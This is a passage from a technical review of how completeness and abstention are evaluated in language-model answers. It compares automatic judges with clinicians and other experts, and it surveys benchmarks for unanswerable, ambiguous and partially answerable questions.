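After the researchers chose a new cutoff to suit the real notes, the single-call method caught 32.2% of the omissions with a false-alarm rate of 5.2%. They didn't try a new setting for the pipeline on these notes. When the pipeline flagged a note with a verified omission, a rough comparison of the wording indicated that it named the same missing fact as the panel in 34 of 45 cases.

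Errors may also be easier to detect when researchers plant them. The best of the eight ordinary judges had a paired discrimination of 0.939 on facts that Fox and colleagues had added or altered, but 0.827 on errors from MEDEC, a collection labelled by doctors. Part of that drop comes from the missing source, because MEDEC has no transcripts to check against.

Some of the false alarms on real notes are probably genuine omissions that the panel passed over. In a related study of the same scribes, changing how strict reviewers should be raised the share of notes with something to report from 27.8% to 96.5%. When faults occur naturally, the false-alarm rate depends as much on the reviewing standard as on the judge.

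## How expert readers and automatic judges differ on what is missing

An experimenter who deletes a fact from an answer knows what is missing, but with an ordinary answer someone has to decide what is missing, usually an expert in the subject. A judge model that disagrees with the expert may have failed to detect a gap, or it may be applying a different standard for what the answer needed.

### Judges against clinicians

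*Same Verdict, Different Reasons* (DeLucia, Huang and colleagues, 2026) compared judge models with clinicians on chatbot answers to patients' questions. One of its datasets, MedExpert, has 108 questions that clinicians wrote about prenatal care and young adults' mental health, each with answers from five models. Clinicians listed what each answer left out and how much harm each omission could do. An answer counted as incomplete if its worst omission was at least moderately harmful, and 34% of the answers were incomplete by this standard. Another 1,281 answers came from HealthBench, which has a list of criteria written by doctors for each conversation.

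The judge models were Llama 3.3 70B, GPT-5 Mini and OpenBioLLM-70B, a version of Llama with extra medical training. They used three rubrics. The first was a three-point scale for the question "Does the answer omit any content it shouldn't?" The second was a five-point scale based on potential harm. The third was a checklist written for each question, with each item marked as met or not met. Doctors wrote the checklists for HealthBench, while the judge model wrote them for MedExpert.

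AUROC, which here measures how well a judge ranked incomplete answers below complete ones, ranged from 0.49 to 0.56 on MedExpert and, excluding the HealthBench checklist, from 0.50 to 0.66 on HealthBench. To catch 90% of the incomplete answers, clinicians would have had to read 90 to 92% of all the answers, no improvement on the 90% required when reading at random. OpenBioLLM's medical training gave it no advantage.

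OpenBioLLM-70B flagged only 1% of the incomplete HealthBench answers when it used a three-point rubric. According to DeLucia and colleagues, a 2025 study by Yella Diekmann and others had found that the model, using the same rubric, agreed with human annotators about missing content 89% of the time. But if most answers have nothing missing, a judge that never flags anything will agree with the annotators on most of them.

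### Why F1 can rise without better ranking

DeLucia and colleagues also gave the judges clinician-scored examples and told them to search for missing information. Every judge's F1 on HealthBench rose. Here F1 combines the share of flagged answers that are incomplete with the share of incomplete answers that the judge flags.

| Judge and rubric (HealthBench) | F1 without examples | F1 with examples | AUROC without examples | AUROC with examples |
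|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3, five-point | 0.42 | 0.75 | 0.65 | 0.64 |
| GPT-5 Mini, five-point | 0.76 | 0.83 | 0.66 | 0.62 |
| GPT-5 Mini, three-point | 0.54 | 0.67 | 0.64 | 0.58 |
| Llama 3.3, three-point | 0.07 | 0.61 | 0.53 | 0.63 |
| OpenBioLLM, five-point | 0.20 | 0.65 | 0.53 | 0.59 |
| OpenBioLLM, three-point | 0.01 | 0.39 | 0.50 | 0.54 |

In the clearest case, Llama's F1 rose from 0.42 to 0.75 with the five-point rubric, but it was no better at telling incomplete answers from complete ones. It scored answers more harshly, so it flagged 68% of the incomplete answers instead of 27%, along with many more complete ones. Moving the cutoff for a flag on the original scores would have had a similar effect.

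A judge can score well on HealthBench by being harsh, because 77% of the answers in this sample count as incomplete. A judge that flagged every answer would be right 77% of the time and would miss no incomplete answers, giving it an F1 of 0.87, higher than any judge in the table. On MedExpert, flagging every answer would give an F1 of 0.51, and the best judge scored 0.52.

AUROC rose by 0.04 to 0.10 for the three judges that had originally flagged the fewest incomplete answers, although the paper describes it as flat in all cases. Those judges had given nearly every answer a passing score, and tied scores pull AUROC towards 0.5. The examples spread the scores out, so AUROC could better reflect whatever ability the judges had to rank the answers. It still didn't exceed 0.63 for any of the three.

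### The same verdict for different reasons

A clinician and an automatic judge can both call an answer incomplete but identify different gaps. In one case, a chatbot answered a question about lifting weights during pregnancy. The clinician wanted a warning against weights that could drop on the abdomen. The judge flagged the lack of advice on when to stop exercising and of any mention of conditions, such as preeclampsia, that rule out lifting.

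In 8,725 cases, the clinician and the judge both rated an answer "incomplete". The judge named the clinician's main concern in 24.6% of these cases, gave reasons that overlapped with it in 45.2% and gave entirely different reasons in 30.2%. The judge was not penalized for raising extra complaints. A system that rewrote answers using the judge's comments would therefore often leave the clinician's concern unaddressed.

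These percentages are approximate because GPT-5 Mini, which was also one of the judges, compared the reasons. A different reason is also not necessarily wrong, and the reply about weightlifting may well have needed both warnings.

When a judge flagged an answer that the clinicians had accepted, the usual cause was a gap they considered non-essential (50 to 81% of cases, depending on the rubric). When it passed an answer they had rejected, it usually showed no sign of detecting the omission (49 to 77%). With the three-point rubric, adding examples reduced the share of undetected omissions from 77% to 50%, but the share that the judge detected and rated unimportant rose by 27 points, so nearly all the improvement in detection was offset by this other kind of error.

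### What HealthBench labels mean

*ClinConsensus* (2026), a Chinese medical benchmark, includes a detailed comparison with HealthBench. For HealthBench, 262 physicians wrote 48,562 criteria for 5,000 conversations, with a median of 11 per conversation. GPT-4.1 decides which criteria an answer meets. Answers earn points for desirable content and lose them for undesirable content, so an answer can omit an urgent warning and make up the points elsewhere. *ClinConsensus* limits this by giving no credit to an answer that meets fewer than 10 of its 30 criteria, though an answer could still meet 10 without the urgent warning.

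HealthBench doesn't include a completeness score for each answer, so DeLucia and colleagues created one. They had GPT-4.1 check the dataset's "ideal" answer for each conversation against the doctors' positive criteria, and counted it as complete if it met at least 75% of them. By that rule, 77% of the "ideal" answers are incomplete. Some of those answers are probably poor, but many of the lists of criteria probably also include more than a single good answer would contain.

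The "clinician" label on a HealthBench answer combines doctors' criteria, a model's verdicts and the researchers' cutoff. In the original HealthBench study, GPT-4.1's verdicts matched those of clinicians well but imperfectly, with an F1 of 0.79. MedExpert's labels come directly from clinicians, and the automatic judges did worse on them.

DeLucia and colleagues rightly excluded the HealthBench checklist results, which are circular because the judges applied the same criteria that GPT-4.1 had used to create the labels. Still, the judges' AUROC of 0.85 to 0.93 shows that three different models, given the doctors' list, largely agreed with GPT-4.1 about which answers covered it. When the models had to write their own lists for MedExpert, AUROC was 0.50 or 0.51. The datasets differ in other ways too, but this suggests that deciding what belongs on the list is harder than checking an answer against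 it. The judges in Fox and colleagues' study got better at detecting planted omissions once they had a list of facts, but that list could be drawn from a transcript, and a patient's question comes with no such source.

Physicians also disagree with each other. *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (2026) analyses 60,896 verdicts by 186 physicians on whether an answer met a given criterion. Two physicians judged most cases, and physicians disagreed in 22.5% of cases. Two people passing items at random at the physicians' overall rate of 77% would disagree about 35% of the time. Disagreement was lowest on hedging (19.2%) and highest on seeking more context from the user (30.0%).

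These physicians were applying existing criteria. Two doctors writing separate lists for the same question would probably differ more, because their lists would match only if they also agreed on what matters. An AUROC of 0.56 against one clinician's list of omissions is poor, but a second clinician wouldn't score a perfect 1 against that list either.

### Marking something that isn't there

Sachdeva and colleagues built HaluQuestQA from 698 Reddit questions on seven subjects, from physics to law. Its experts were 22 to 32 years old and had degree-level training in their subject, a looser standard than being a practising clinician. They marked about 1,800 passages as errors of five types: misconceptions in the question, factuality, relevance, completeness and references (unhelpful links, examples or analogies).

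The paper gives the percentages of short and long passages within each type, which roughly suggest about 590 passages for completeness, 430 for references and 280 for factuality, with relevance and misconceptions making up the rest. Completeness would then account for about a third of all the marks.

Experts were instructed to mark any passage that needed more detail, or to label the whole answer if the information was absent altogether, because missing text can't be highlighted. One GPT-4 answer compared a mortgage with paying cash for a house but left out the drawbacks of each. Sachdeva and colleagues therefore labelled all eight of its sentences as incomplete when they trained a model to find incomplete sentences, although most of the sentences had nothing wrong with them individually.

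The trained model, based on Llama 2 13B, picked exactly the sentences that the experts had marked in 37% of cases, compared with 25% for GPT-3.5. These are old models, and newer ones would probably do better. But scores on this task are low partly because information missing from an answer has no location in it to mark.

Experts also used the completeness label for several different problems. One complained that an answer used the term "supersampling" without explaining it properly. Another said that a reply about spam calls only hinted at why nobody had solved the problem, although the user had asked. A third objected to the claim that artificial ingredients in diet sodas can contribute to poor health, because such ingredients "do not necessarily contribute to poor health". This objection is about whether the claim is true, but the expert labeled it a completeness error.

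Sachdeva and colleagues found that experts preferred GPT-4's answer to the human one 81% of the time. For about 15% of the questions, they also measured how well experts agreed on which answer was better overall. They used Krippendorff's alpha, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. Alpha averaged 0.36, ranging from 0.59 in law to 0.01 in physics. These scores cover only overall preference, so they don't show whether two experts would mark the same gaps in an answer.

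### True statements that mislead

Scientists are about as well placed as anyone to notice what a summary of their own paper leaves out. In *An Expert Schema for Evaluating Large Language Model Errors in Scholarly Question-Answering*, Martin-Boyle, Humphreys and colleagues (2026) had scientists question a system about papers they had written. The system used Mixtral 8x7B, an older open model, with passages retrieved from the papers. The team developed a list of 20 error patterns from two scientists' comments on 68 answers, then tested it with ten other scientists.

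Martin-Boyle and colleagues keep correctness and completeness separate in the schema because errors and omissions need different fixes. An answer can fail on either or both. For example, an answer that compares several papers only in general terms and attributes findings to the wrong papers fails on both.

Some examples are harder to classify as either incomplete or inaccurate. When asked how engineers had characterised a microphone's performance, the system correctly named four measurements, including sensitivity and background noise. It left out the frequency and sound pressure used for calibration, the equipment and the test conditions. The experts said the description would be inaccurate without these details because the performance figures depend on them. Every claim in the answer was true, but a reader would misunderstand what the measurements meant.

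Another answer described the "shake-down testing" (trial run before regular use) of a microphone array. It gave accurate details of one test but didn't mention the main one, which came first and taught the engineers most of what they learned. The expert called the answer "accurate but incomplete" and also recorded an error in the chronology. A model developer who reviewed the same feedback recorded only that detail was missing.

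The same thing could happen with an answer about the Panama Canal. It might say, correctly, that Panama declared independence from Colombia in November 1903 and signed a canal treaty with the United States two weeks later. If it leaves out the American warships, a reader could easily conclude that the United States made a deal with a country that had freed itself. Factual precision would still be perfect, and recall would drop by one fact, just as it would if the answer left out Goethals.

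Martin-Boyle and colleagues removed their initial code for misleading content because many kinds of error can mislead. That makes sense for a list of causes, but a score based on the list won't show which omissions change the meaning of what remains. An evaluator could find out by asking people what they concluded from the answer, with questions such as "What part did the United States play in Panama's independence?"

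An answer can also be true throughout and address the wrong question. One scientist asked how diffractive optics are made and got an account of their properties and uses. "None of it's wrong," the scientist said, "But it's not the question that was asked." This is both a relevance failure and an omission, because the space that should have gone to manufacturing went to something else. (Questions with false premises cause a related problem but need their own tests.)

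The ten scientists first commented freely and then went through the answers again with a checklist based on the schema. Without the checklist, eight of them noticed at least one answer that missed a paper's main point, and eight noticed missing details. Only one noticed invented citation details, compared with eight who found them using the checklist. The scientists seem to have been good at spotting missing content in work they knew well, but much less likely to check the references. A second reading might have turned up some of the citation errors even without a checklist. Several scientists also worried that readers who didn't know a paper wouldn't realise that an answer had ignored an important section.

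### Matching human preferences

Researchers can also test a metric by having it choose between two answers and checking whether people made the same choice. Fan, Ling and colleagues (2026) collected 7,323 such comparisons for 1,618 questions in English and Chinese in *LFQA-E*. Annotators took the key points from a reference answer, looked for them in both candidates, and chose the more complete and accurate one or declared a tie. Pairs of annotators had a kappa of about 0.65, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement.

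Three other people with doctorates matched these choices 80% of the time on average. GPT-5 matched them 62.5% of the time, GPT-4o 57.5% and ROUGE 52.6%. The test is hard by design because it pairs answers of similar quality. Ties explain part of the gap. GPT-4o correctly identified only 9% of the English ties and 15% of the Chinese ones, and none of the six other models tested on ties did better.

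Fan and colleagues found that the most common errors of two judge models were failing to pick out the key points and failing to penalise irrelevant or false details. Judges also disagreed with each other. On the English questions, GPT-4o and o1-mini had a kappa of 0.43, but GPT-4o and Qwen2.5-32B had a kappa of 0.06, barely above chance. Changing the judge could therefore change which model wins an evaluation.

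Jahan and colleagues got slightly higher figures on their collection of 1.3 million human preferences. GPT-4o matched people's choices 69% of the time, while Gemini 2.5 Flash and Llama 4 Scout each matched them 68% of the time. Their simple statistical model, which uses only nine scores for qualities such as completeness and coherence, also reached 68%. Coherence had the largest weight in that model, ahead of completeness.

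It isn't clear how much higher a perfect judge could score on this data. Many of the preferences are votes on Reddit and Stack Exchange, where a comment counts as preferred to another if it was posted later but has a higher score. Voters may reward a joke or a familiar opinion, and they had no instructions to look for missing facts.

### Length, wording and a judge's own answers

Length affects automatic judges even when people don't reward it. GPT-4o disagreed with the human choice in 419 of the cases that Jahan and colleagues tested, and it preferred the longer answer in 248 of them (59%). Xian and colleagues found that judge models rarely gave long answers low scores, although people sometimes did. Xian and colleagues write in their introduction that such judges have no significant length bias, but they report in their results and conclusion that the judges tend to favour longer answers.

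Some of a judge's preference for longer answers may be justified, since a longer answer has more room for the expected facts. Researchers could separate the effect of length from that of coverage by comparing answers that cover the same facts at different lengths. If a judge still prefers the longer answer, its high completeness scores may partly reflect padding.

Small changes in wording can also affect automatic judges. When Jahan and colleagues made changes that preserved meaning, such as swapping letters within important words, GPT-4o's accuracy fell by about 11% relative to its original level. Replacing words with synonyms lowered it by about 3%. Some judges also ranked three answers inconsistently, preferring A to B, B to C and C to A. GPT-4o did this in 4.7% of the tests and Gemini 2.5 Flash in 15.3%.

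Xian and colleagues found that GPT-4o, when given detailed criteria, tended to favour answers with rarer words. GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 and Gemini 2.0 each scored their own answers higher than the other two judges did. The ranking of the models stayed the same, so rankings may be safer to use than scores.

Detailed criteria helped overall. On open-ended questions, GPT-4o's ratings had a rank correlation of 0.85 with human ratings, while ROUGE-L had almost none. On ambiguous factual questions, the criteria raised GPT-4o's correlation from 0.42 to 0.55. Judges also agreed with people slightly more on how informative an answer was than on whether it was correct. This is compatible with the experiments with planted faults, in which judges were much worse at finding omissions than errors, because a judge can tell that an answer contains plenty of information without noticing that one particular fact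 is absent.

### Where experts disagree about completeness

People can agree about which of two answers is more complete and still disagree about which is better. Sachdeva and colleagues had three annotators compare original answers with versions that a model had revised to fill gaps. Agreement averaged 0.83 on which version was more comprehensive but only 0.31 on which they preferred. For ambiguous factual questions, the figures were 0.86 and 0.02. The revisions were meant to add content, so completeness was probably easier to judge here than in most comparisons.

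An expert can therefore tell fairly well whether an answer contains a given fact, or whether it misses the main point of a paper the expert wrote. How much an omission matters is more a question of judgment. Two clinicians who applied Fox and colleagues' grading scheme stayed within about a grade of each other, but one tended to give higher grades than the other.

Some of the disagreement comes from different definitions of completeness. DeLucia and colleagues list several from medical research. One counts an answer as complete if it responds to everything the patient asked. Another requires the answer to capture the key ideas of a reference answer. The definition used for MedExpert requires the answer to include any information whose absence could cause harm. A reply that answers every question about exercise in pregnancy but omits a warning sign is complete under the first definition but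 not under the MedExpert one.

Giving a judge the right definition isn't enough. The five-point rubric used MedExpert's definition of harm, but its AUROC on that dataset was no higher than 0.56.

Benchmark designers could measure this disagreement by having several experts separately list the facts they expect in an answer. If every historian lists Colombia's rejection of the treaty but only one in five lists Goethals's appointment, an answer that omits the rejection has a clear gap. The historians disagree about whether an answer needs to mention the appointment, so the score could give that fact less weight.

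## Tests with questions that cannot be answered as asked

Grading against a list of expected facts only works if the question has a good answer. Some questions don't, such as the one about why Colombia agreed to the canal. A model should abstain from answering these directly, which can include asking the user for a missing detail.

*AbstentionBench*, a 2025 collection of tests from Meta, gives six reasons why a model may need to abstain from answering a question. The table applies them to the canal and adds a seventh, evidence that covers only part of the question.

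| Reason | Example | A good reply |
|---|---|---|
| False premise | Why did Colombia agree to the canal? | Corrects the premise |
| Missing context | What toll will my ship pay? | Asks about the ship |
| Unclear intent | When did work on the canal begin? | Asks which project, or covers both |
| Unknown answer | How would Panama have developed without a canal? | Says that nobody knows |
| Outdated information | How long are ships waiting this week? | Warns that its information may be old |
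| Subjectivity | Was Roosevelt right to send warships? | Sets out the main views |
| Partial evidence | How did the canal come to be built? (given documents on the French effort only) | Answers that part and names the gap |

The types overlap, and a long answer can deal with some of them without declining any part of the question. For example, it can give both the French and the American starting dates. But it can't give the toll if the question leaves out the ship's size, because the toll depends on it.

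### Why a completeness score misfires

Suppose a model answers the question about Colombia's agreement with one sentence saying that Colombia's congress rejected the treaty. This reply covers one of the ten expected facts for the canal's history. A reply that invents economic motives for Colombia but also mentions the French failure, the Senate vote and the canal's opening covers three, so the worse reply gets the higher score. If the evaluator decides that an unanswerable question has no expected facts, recall is undefined because its denominator is zero.

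Evaluators can handle a false premise fairly simply by making the correction a required item on the list. For a question with an unknown answer, they need an item such as "says that nobody knows". But they have to know in advance that the question is faulty.

Precision scores can also wrongly penalize a model for saying that it lacks information. In *When the Knowledge Runs Out*, Mohammadi (2026) applied a standard faithfulness score, which measures precision against the supplied material, to 20 responses. All 20 scored below the maximum, including five that he had judged free of unsupported claims. The metric counts "I don't have that information" as an unsupported statement because the material doesn't say what the model lacks.

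### AbstentionBench and reasoning models

*AbstentionBench* started with a shortlist of 82 datasets and kept 17 in which at least some questions call for abstention. It added three more, made from standard mathematics and science tests by deleting the context before the final question. The 20 datasets contain over 35,000 unanswerable questions, plus answerable ones to show whether a model abstains too often.

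A response counts as an abstention if it avoids answering directly, which includes expressing uncertainty, adding caveats or answering only some parts of the question. A small judge model, Llama 3.1 8B, classifies each response as an abstention or not, and it was right 88% of the time on a hand-labelled sample. The main score is abstention recall, which is how often the tested model abstains on questions that call for it.

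This definition could be too generous to long answers. Three paragraphs on Colombia's supposed motives followed by a caveat about limited sources might pass.

The 20 models included GPT-4o, o1, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Llama 3.1 405B. Recall ranged from near perfect on one set of questions with unknown answers to near zero on a medical dataset. Larger Llama models did hardly any better than smaller ones.

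Most surprisingly, models abstained less after reasoning training, which teaches them to work through a problem at length before answering. The researchers compared two reasoning models, DeepSeek R1 Distill Llama 70B and s1.1 32B, with the ordinary chat models they were built from. The reasoning models abstained 24% less on average, and they also abstained less in mathematics and science, the subjects this training is meant to improve. Letting s1.1 reason for longer raised its accuracy on answerable questions, but its abstention recall stayed flat or fell. Its reasoning often included doubts that its final answer left out.

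Two models are weak evidence for a claim about reasoning in general, and changing o1's reasoning effort gave mixed results. A system prompt describing when to abstain raised recall for both kinds of model without causing much unnecessary abstention, so part of the problem was probably that the models lacked instructions.

### What has changed since

Later comparisons mostly support the finding. *Rewarding Efficient Reasoning Improves Abstention on Underspecified Tasks in Reasoning Models* (Tsvilodub, Höth and colleagues, September 2026) compared six pairs of models and found that the reasoning versions had a larger gap between how well they answered and how well they abstained. *The Yes-Man Syndrome* (2026), which tests models as planners for robots, found that higher reasoning effort made GPT 5.4 abstain less.

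Reasoning models may notice that a question is faulty and answer it anyway. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly*, interrupted open models partway through unanswerable mathematics problems that they had failed. The models could often explain the fault, but the prompt had revealed that there was one by asking why the question was unanswerable. Better evidence comes from a simple classifier that reads a model's internal activations. By the end of the reasoning, it could usually tell answerable from unanswerable problems with over 80% accuracy. Monitoring this signal and prompting the model to abstain when it appeared raised Qwen3-14B's abstention rate from 54% to 78% on one dataset, while accuracy on answerable problems fell from 66.6% to 65.0%.

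Tsvilodub and colleagues changed the training instead. They found that models needed at most about a quarter of their reasoning to identify what was missing, and the rest was largely redundant. Their reward therefore penalises reasoning that continues after that point:

reward = 0.5 + 0.5 × (1 if the response is correct, otherwise 0) − 0.5 × (share of the reasoning after the first mention of missing information)

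Abstaining on an unanswerable question counts as correct. A model that spots the missing ship size in sentence 20 but reasons for 100 sentences before abstaining scores 0.5 + 0.5 − 0.4 = 0.6. If it abstains after 25 sentences, it scores 0.9.

Across four models of 4 to 8 billion parameters, abstention recall rose by 0.175 on average (reported as 14.7% in the abstract). Reasoning became 44% shorter, and accuracy on answerable questions fell by about 0.03. This shows that reasoning training doesn't have to damage abstention. The evidence that efficiency caused the improvement is weaker, because a reward for correctness alone also improved abstention and lowered accuracy by only 0.02. About 60% of the training questions were unanswerable, and rewards for abstaining on them may account for much of the gain. The efficiency term did better than a plain length penalty, which lowered accuracy by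 0.09.

Very little training may be enough to teach a model to abstain from unanswerable questions. Li and Gu (2026), in *AbstentionOPSD*, trained Qwen3-4B to imitate its own behaviour under a two-sentence prompt instructing it to abstain from such questions. The training took ten steps and used a single problem about a payphone call that omits the initial rate. Abstention on unanswerable questions in mathematics, history and science rose from 47.0% to 86.1%. Unnecessary abstention rose from 0 to 3.2%, and accuracy on answerable questions fell from 90.6% to 87.1%. Using the prompt without training achieved most of the improvement, raising abstention to 74.8% with almost no loss of accuracy.

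These training results come from small models, largely on problems with a deleted detail. Evidence from conversations is more mixed. *MTRAG-UN* (Rosenthal, Katsis and colleagues, 2026) tested models on 666 tasks based on document collections. DeepSeek-V3 and OpenAI's open GPT-OSS models often responded that the documents held no answer, which no model had done well in the benchmark's 2025 predecessor. But when a question was ambiguous, models usually answered one plausible reading of it, even though the prompt told them to ask for clarification.

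### Questions about a long document

*PeerQA* (Baumgärtner, Briscoe and Gurevych, 2025) uses questions that reviewers raised about 208 scientific papers. For each of 579 questions, the papers' authors marked the relevant passages, wrote an answer or flagged the question as unanswerable from the published paper. Some were unanswerable because the authors had replied to the reviewer but never added the information to the paper. These questions are more realistic than those made unanswerable by deleting a sentence from the source text, because a reviewer wanted to know the answer.

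The answerability test contains 383 answerable and 112 unanswerable questions. A model must answer or output "No Answer". A model that always answered would classify 77% of the questions correctly, so the test uses macro-F1, which computes F1 for each class and averages the two. That model would score only 0.44.

Every model leaned toward either answering or declining. Mistral 7B and Command-R tended to answer, while Llama 3 8B and the GPT models tended to decline. Command-R and GPT-4o had the best balance between the two.

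To score the answers, Baumgärtner and colleagues removed the option to decline. This ensured an answer to every answerable question, but the two sets of scores come from the same models under different instructions. A model that wrote good answers might have declined many of the same questions if allowed to. The answer scores are also rough, since 44% of GPT-3.5's 80 lowest-scoring answers were correct.

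### Missing information that doesn't matter

A question can sometimes be answered even when a fact is missing. If a canal takes ships up to 366 metres long, a 400-metre ship can't use it, so the answer doesn't depend on the ship's width. The width would be needed to tell whether a 300-metre ship could use the canal.

*ClinDet-Bench* (Watanabe, Kobashi and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models could make this distinction with medical scoring systems. One is the CHADS₂ score for stroke risk in patients with an irregular heartbeat. It gives one point each for heart failure, high blood pressure, age of at least 75 and diabetes, and two for a previous stroke. Two or more points mean high risk. A patient with a previous stroke is therefore at high risk even if nothing else is known. An 80-year-old whose other details are missing could have anything from one to six points, so the right answer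 is "unable to determine".

In general, a case is determinable if its lowest possible score reaches the threshold or its highest possible score falls short of it. The benchmark has 94 cases from 16 scoring systems. Each model faced only the systems that it had explained correctly, so ignorance of the rules can't account for its mistakes. These are the shares of correct judgments when the prompt asked for step-by-step reasoning:

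| Model | Complete information | Incomplete but determinable | Undeterminable |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 0.96 | 0.81 | 0.57 |
| o3-pro | 1.00 | 0.97 | 0.38 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.50 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.60 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 1.00 | 0.81 | 0.73 |

Of the 125 wrong responses from all eight models, 102 were premature judgments, in which the model filled in a plausible value for a missing item, often by treating an unmentioned condition as absent. Real doctors' notes often omit conditions that a patient doesn't have, so this assumption may work better in practice than it did here.

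Across models and prompts, scores on undeterminable and determinable cases had a correlation of −0.45. A prompt that stressed the danger of mistakes raised Llama 4 Maverick's score on undeterminable cases to 0.86 but cut its score on determinable ones to 0.62. The same prompt raised Gemini 3 Pro's score on undeterminable cases from 0.50 to 0.67, and the model still got every determinable case right. Watanabe and colleagues' results therefore don't quite support their conclusion that reducing premature judgments inevitably increases unnecessary abstention.

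### The cost of checking premises

Checking for false premises can also lead a model to reject true ones. A common method extracts the assumptions in a question, checks each one and then writes a reply. Suppose a user asks why Colombia rejected the treaty, which it did. If the checker can't confirm the rejection, the model may wrongly tell the user that it didn't happen.

Wang, Shwartz and Gonen (2026), in *Don't 'Well, Actually' Me Unless You Know What You're Talking About*, tested methods for handling false assumptions in questions on four benchmarks, using Gemini 3 Flash and several small open models. Methods that handled false assumptions better tended to handle true ones worse. The weak point was checking whether an assumption was true. On questions about cancer, Gemini without documents rejected 93% of the false assumptions but accepted only 33% of the true ones. On simple facts from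 Wikidata, with web search, it rejected 94% of the false assumptions and accepted 76% of the true ones.

Even with the better result, an assistant could irritate users by often correcting them wrongly. About 13 of 100 labelled questions from real ChatGPT conversations contained false premises. If 100 questions each contained one assumption and 13 of those were false, the Wikidata checker would catch 12 of them and wrongly reject 21 of the 87 true ones, so nearly two thirds of its corrections would be mistaken.

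Wang and colleagues combined the two scores, each on a scale from 1 to 5, by weighting them to match this mix:

overall score = 0.13 × score on false premises + 0.87 × score on true premises

With these weights, a method that gains two points on questions with false premises scores lower overall if it loses more than 0.3 points on questions with true ones. Answering directly, without checking the premise, scored highest.

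That result depends partly on the scoring. For questions with true premises, a response gets full marks if it doesn't try to correct the user, even if its answer is wrong. The study therefore shows that weak checkers make unwarranted corrections, which is a real problem, but not that the rest of the answer gets worse. The weights also treat needless corrections and reinforced false beliefs as equally harmful, which seems doubtful for cancer patients. The researchers acknowledge that 13 out of 100 is a rough estimate that may not suit medicine or law.

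### A faulty question or an ignorant model

"How much did the canal cost?" is ambiguous, because it could mean the cost of the French effort in Panama, the American one or both. "What was the vote count in the Senate in June 1902?" has a definite answer that a model may not know. "I don't know" is a poor reply to either question, because the model should ask for clarification of the first and search for the answer to the second.

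*Beyond "I Don't Know"* (Ren, Wang and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes data uncertainty, where the question cannot be answered, from model uncertainty, where the question is answerable but the model is unable to answer it. Its benchmark has over 3,500 questions, and a model must either answer each one or label it "Data Uncertain" or "Model Uncertain". The unanswerable questions are fixed in advance. Model uncertainty depends on the model, so the researchers count how often it chose "Model Uncertain" among the answerable questions it failed to answer correctly. Each kind of uncertainty has its own F1 score.

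Most of the 18 models were better at identifying faulty questions (data uncertainty) than at acknowledging their own lack of knowledge (model uncertainty). On questions that require a lot of factual knowledge, Gemini 3 Flash scored 72.0 for data uncertainty and 29.0 for model uncertainty. Claude Sonnet 4's scores were closer, at 74.2 and 67.4. On mathematics, the largest Qwen3 model's score for model uncertainty fell from 84.8 to 0.0 when it used extended reasoning, perhaps because it had learned to treat every problem as solvable. But extended reasoning raised Qwen3-32B's score on factual questions from 55.2 to 65.0.

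A model also gets credit for admitting ignorance on a question it could have answered, because declining counts as failing to answer. Evaluations should therefore report answer accuracy alongside these scores.

### Scoring answers and abstentions together

A model can score well on abstention for unanswerable questions by declining everything, so tests also need to measure answer quality, which on its own rewards a model that never declines. An answerable question has three possible outcomes (a correct answer, a wrong answer or an abstention), but an unanswerable one can only lead to a wrong answer or an abstention.

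Wilcox, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Arctic Questions, Missing Answers*, counted all five. They wrote 194 multiple-choice questions about Arctic research with the help of language models. Each question has two versions, one with the correct option and one with a wrong option in its place. Both versions include an option to abstain. No expert checked the questions. The table shows two of the eight models, with approximate figures calculated from the published rates.

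| Outcome, per 100 responses to each version | ChatGPT Astra | ChatGPT 5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|
| Correct option present: chooses it | 34 | 58 |
| Correct option present: chooses a wrong one | 3 | 42 |
| Correct option present: abstains | 63 | 0 |
| Correct option absent: chooses a wrong one | 26 | 98 |
| Correct option absent: abstains | 74 | 2 |

If correct choices and warranted abstentions both count as right, Astra scored 54% and Sol 30%, but Sol would score higher than Astra if fewer than about a quarter of the questions lacked a correct option. This scoring also penalizes a wrong answer to an answerable question no more than an abstention, although Sol gave 42 wrong answers and Astra gave three.

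Wilcox and colleagues call Astra's 63 abstentions false because a correct option was available. But when Astra did choose an option, it was right in about 34 of 37 cases, so many of the abstentions may have been sensible responses to questions it could not answer. Removing the correct option raised Astra's abstention rate by only 11 percentage points, and the average rise across all eight models was 5 points. How often a model abstains seems to depend more on the model than on whether the question has a correct option.

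Long answers have to be scored on precision and coverage instead of simply being marked correct. For answerable questions, an evaluator can report both, counting an abstention as zero coverage, and list unnecessary abstentions separately. For unanswerable questions, the evaluator needs to measure the abstention rate and check whether the reply identifies the actual problem with the question. *Abstain-R1* (2026) scores refusals and the clarifications that follow them separately. A single overall score makes sense only if its weights reflect how often users ask faulty questions and how much each kind of mistake harms them.

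### Questions that the evidence answers in part

Few benchmarks score the parts of an answer separately when the evidence covers only some of the question. *MTRAG* (2025) labels questions as partially answerable, but the label doesn't show which parts the model should answer. In *RaguTeam at SemEval-2026 Task 8* (2026), five models scored between 0.61 and 0.65 on 47 partially answerable questions, compared with 0.75 to 0.78 on fully answerable ones. These overall scores don't show whether the models left out supported facts or invented unsupported ones.

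Mohammadi scores each part of a question separately. Each of his 30 cases has a three-part question and reference material covering one, two or all three parts. An answer to a covered part can be correct, correct with an unsupported claim added, or missing. For an uncovered part, the model should make no claim. Refusals on safety grounds have a separate label. Without further instructions, Claude Haiku 4.5 made unsupported claims about 71% of the uncovered parts and Llama 3.1 8B about 90%. A one-sentence instruction to answer only from the material reduced these rates to 0% and 6%. With this instruction, Llama failed to answer 7% of the covered parts, and Claude answered all of them.

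The remaining errors were subtler. For example, when the material said that many job sites prohibit bots, a model would answer with a flat "no". Judges disagreed about such cases. With the instruction in place, the Haiku judge found added claims in 2% of Claude Haiku's covered parts, while the stronger Claude Sonnet 5.5 judge found them in 17%. One researcher ran this pilot, wrote the cases and labelled the samples himself, so the method is more useful than the exact rates.

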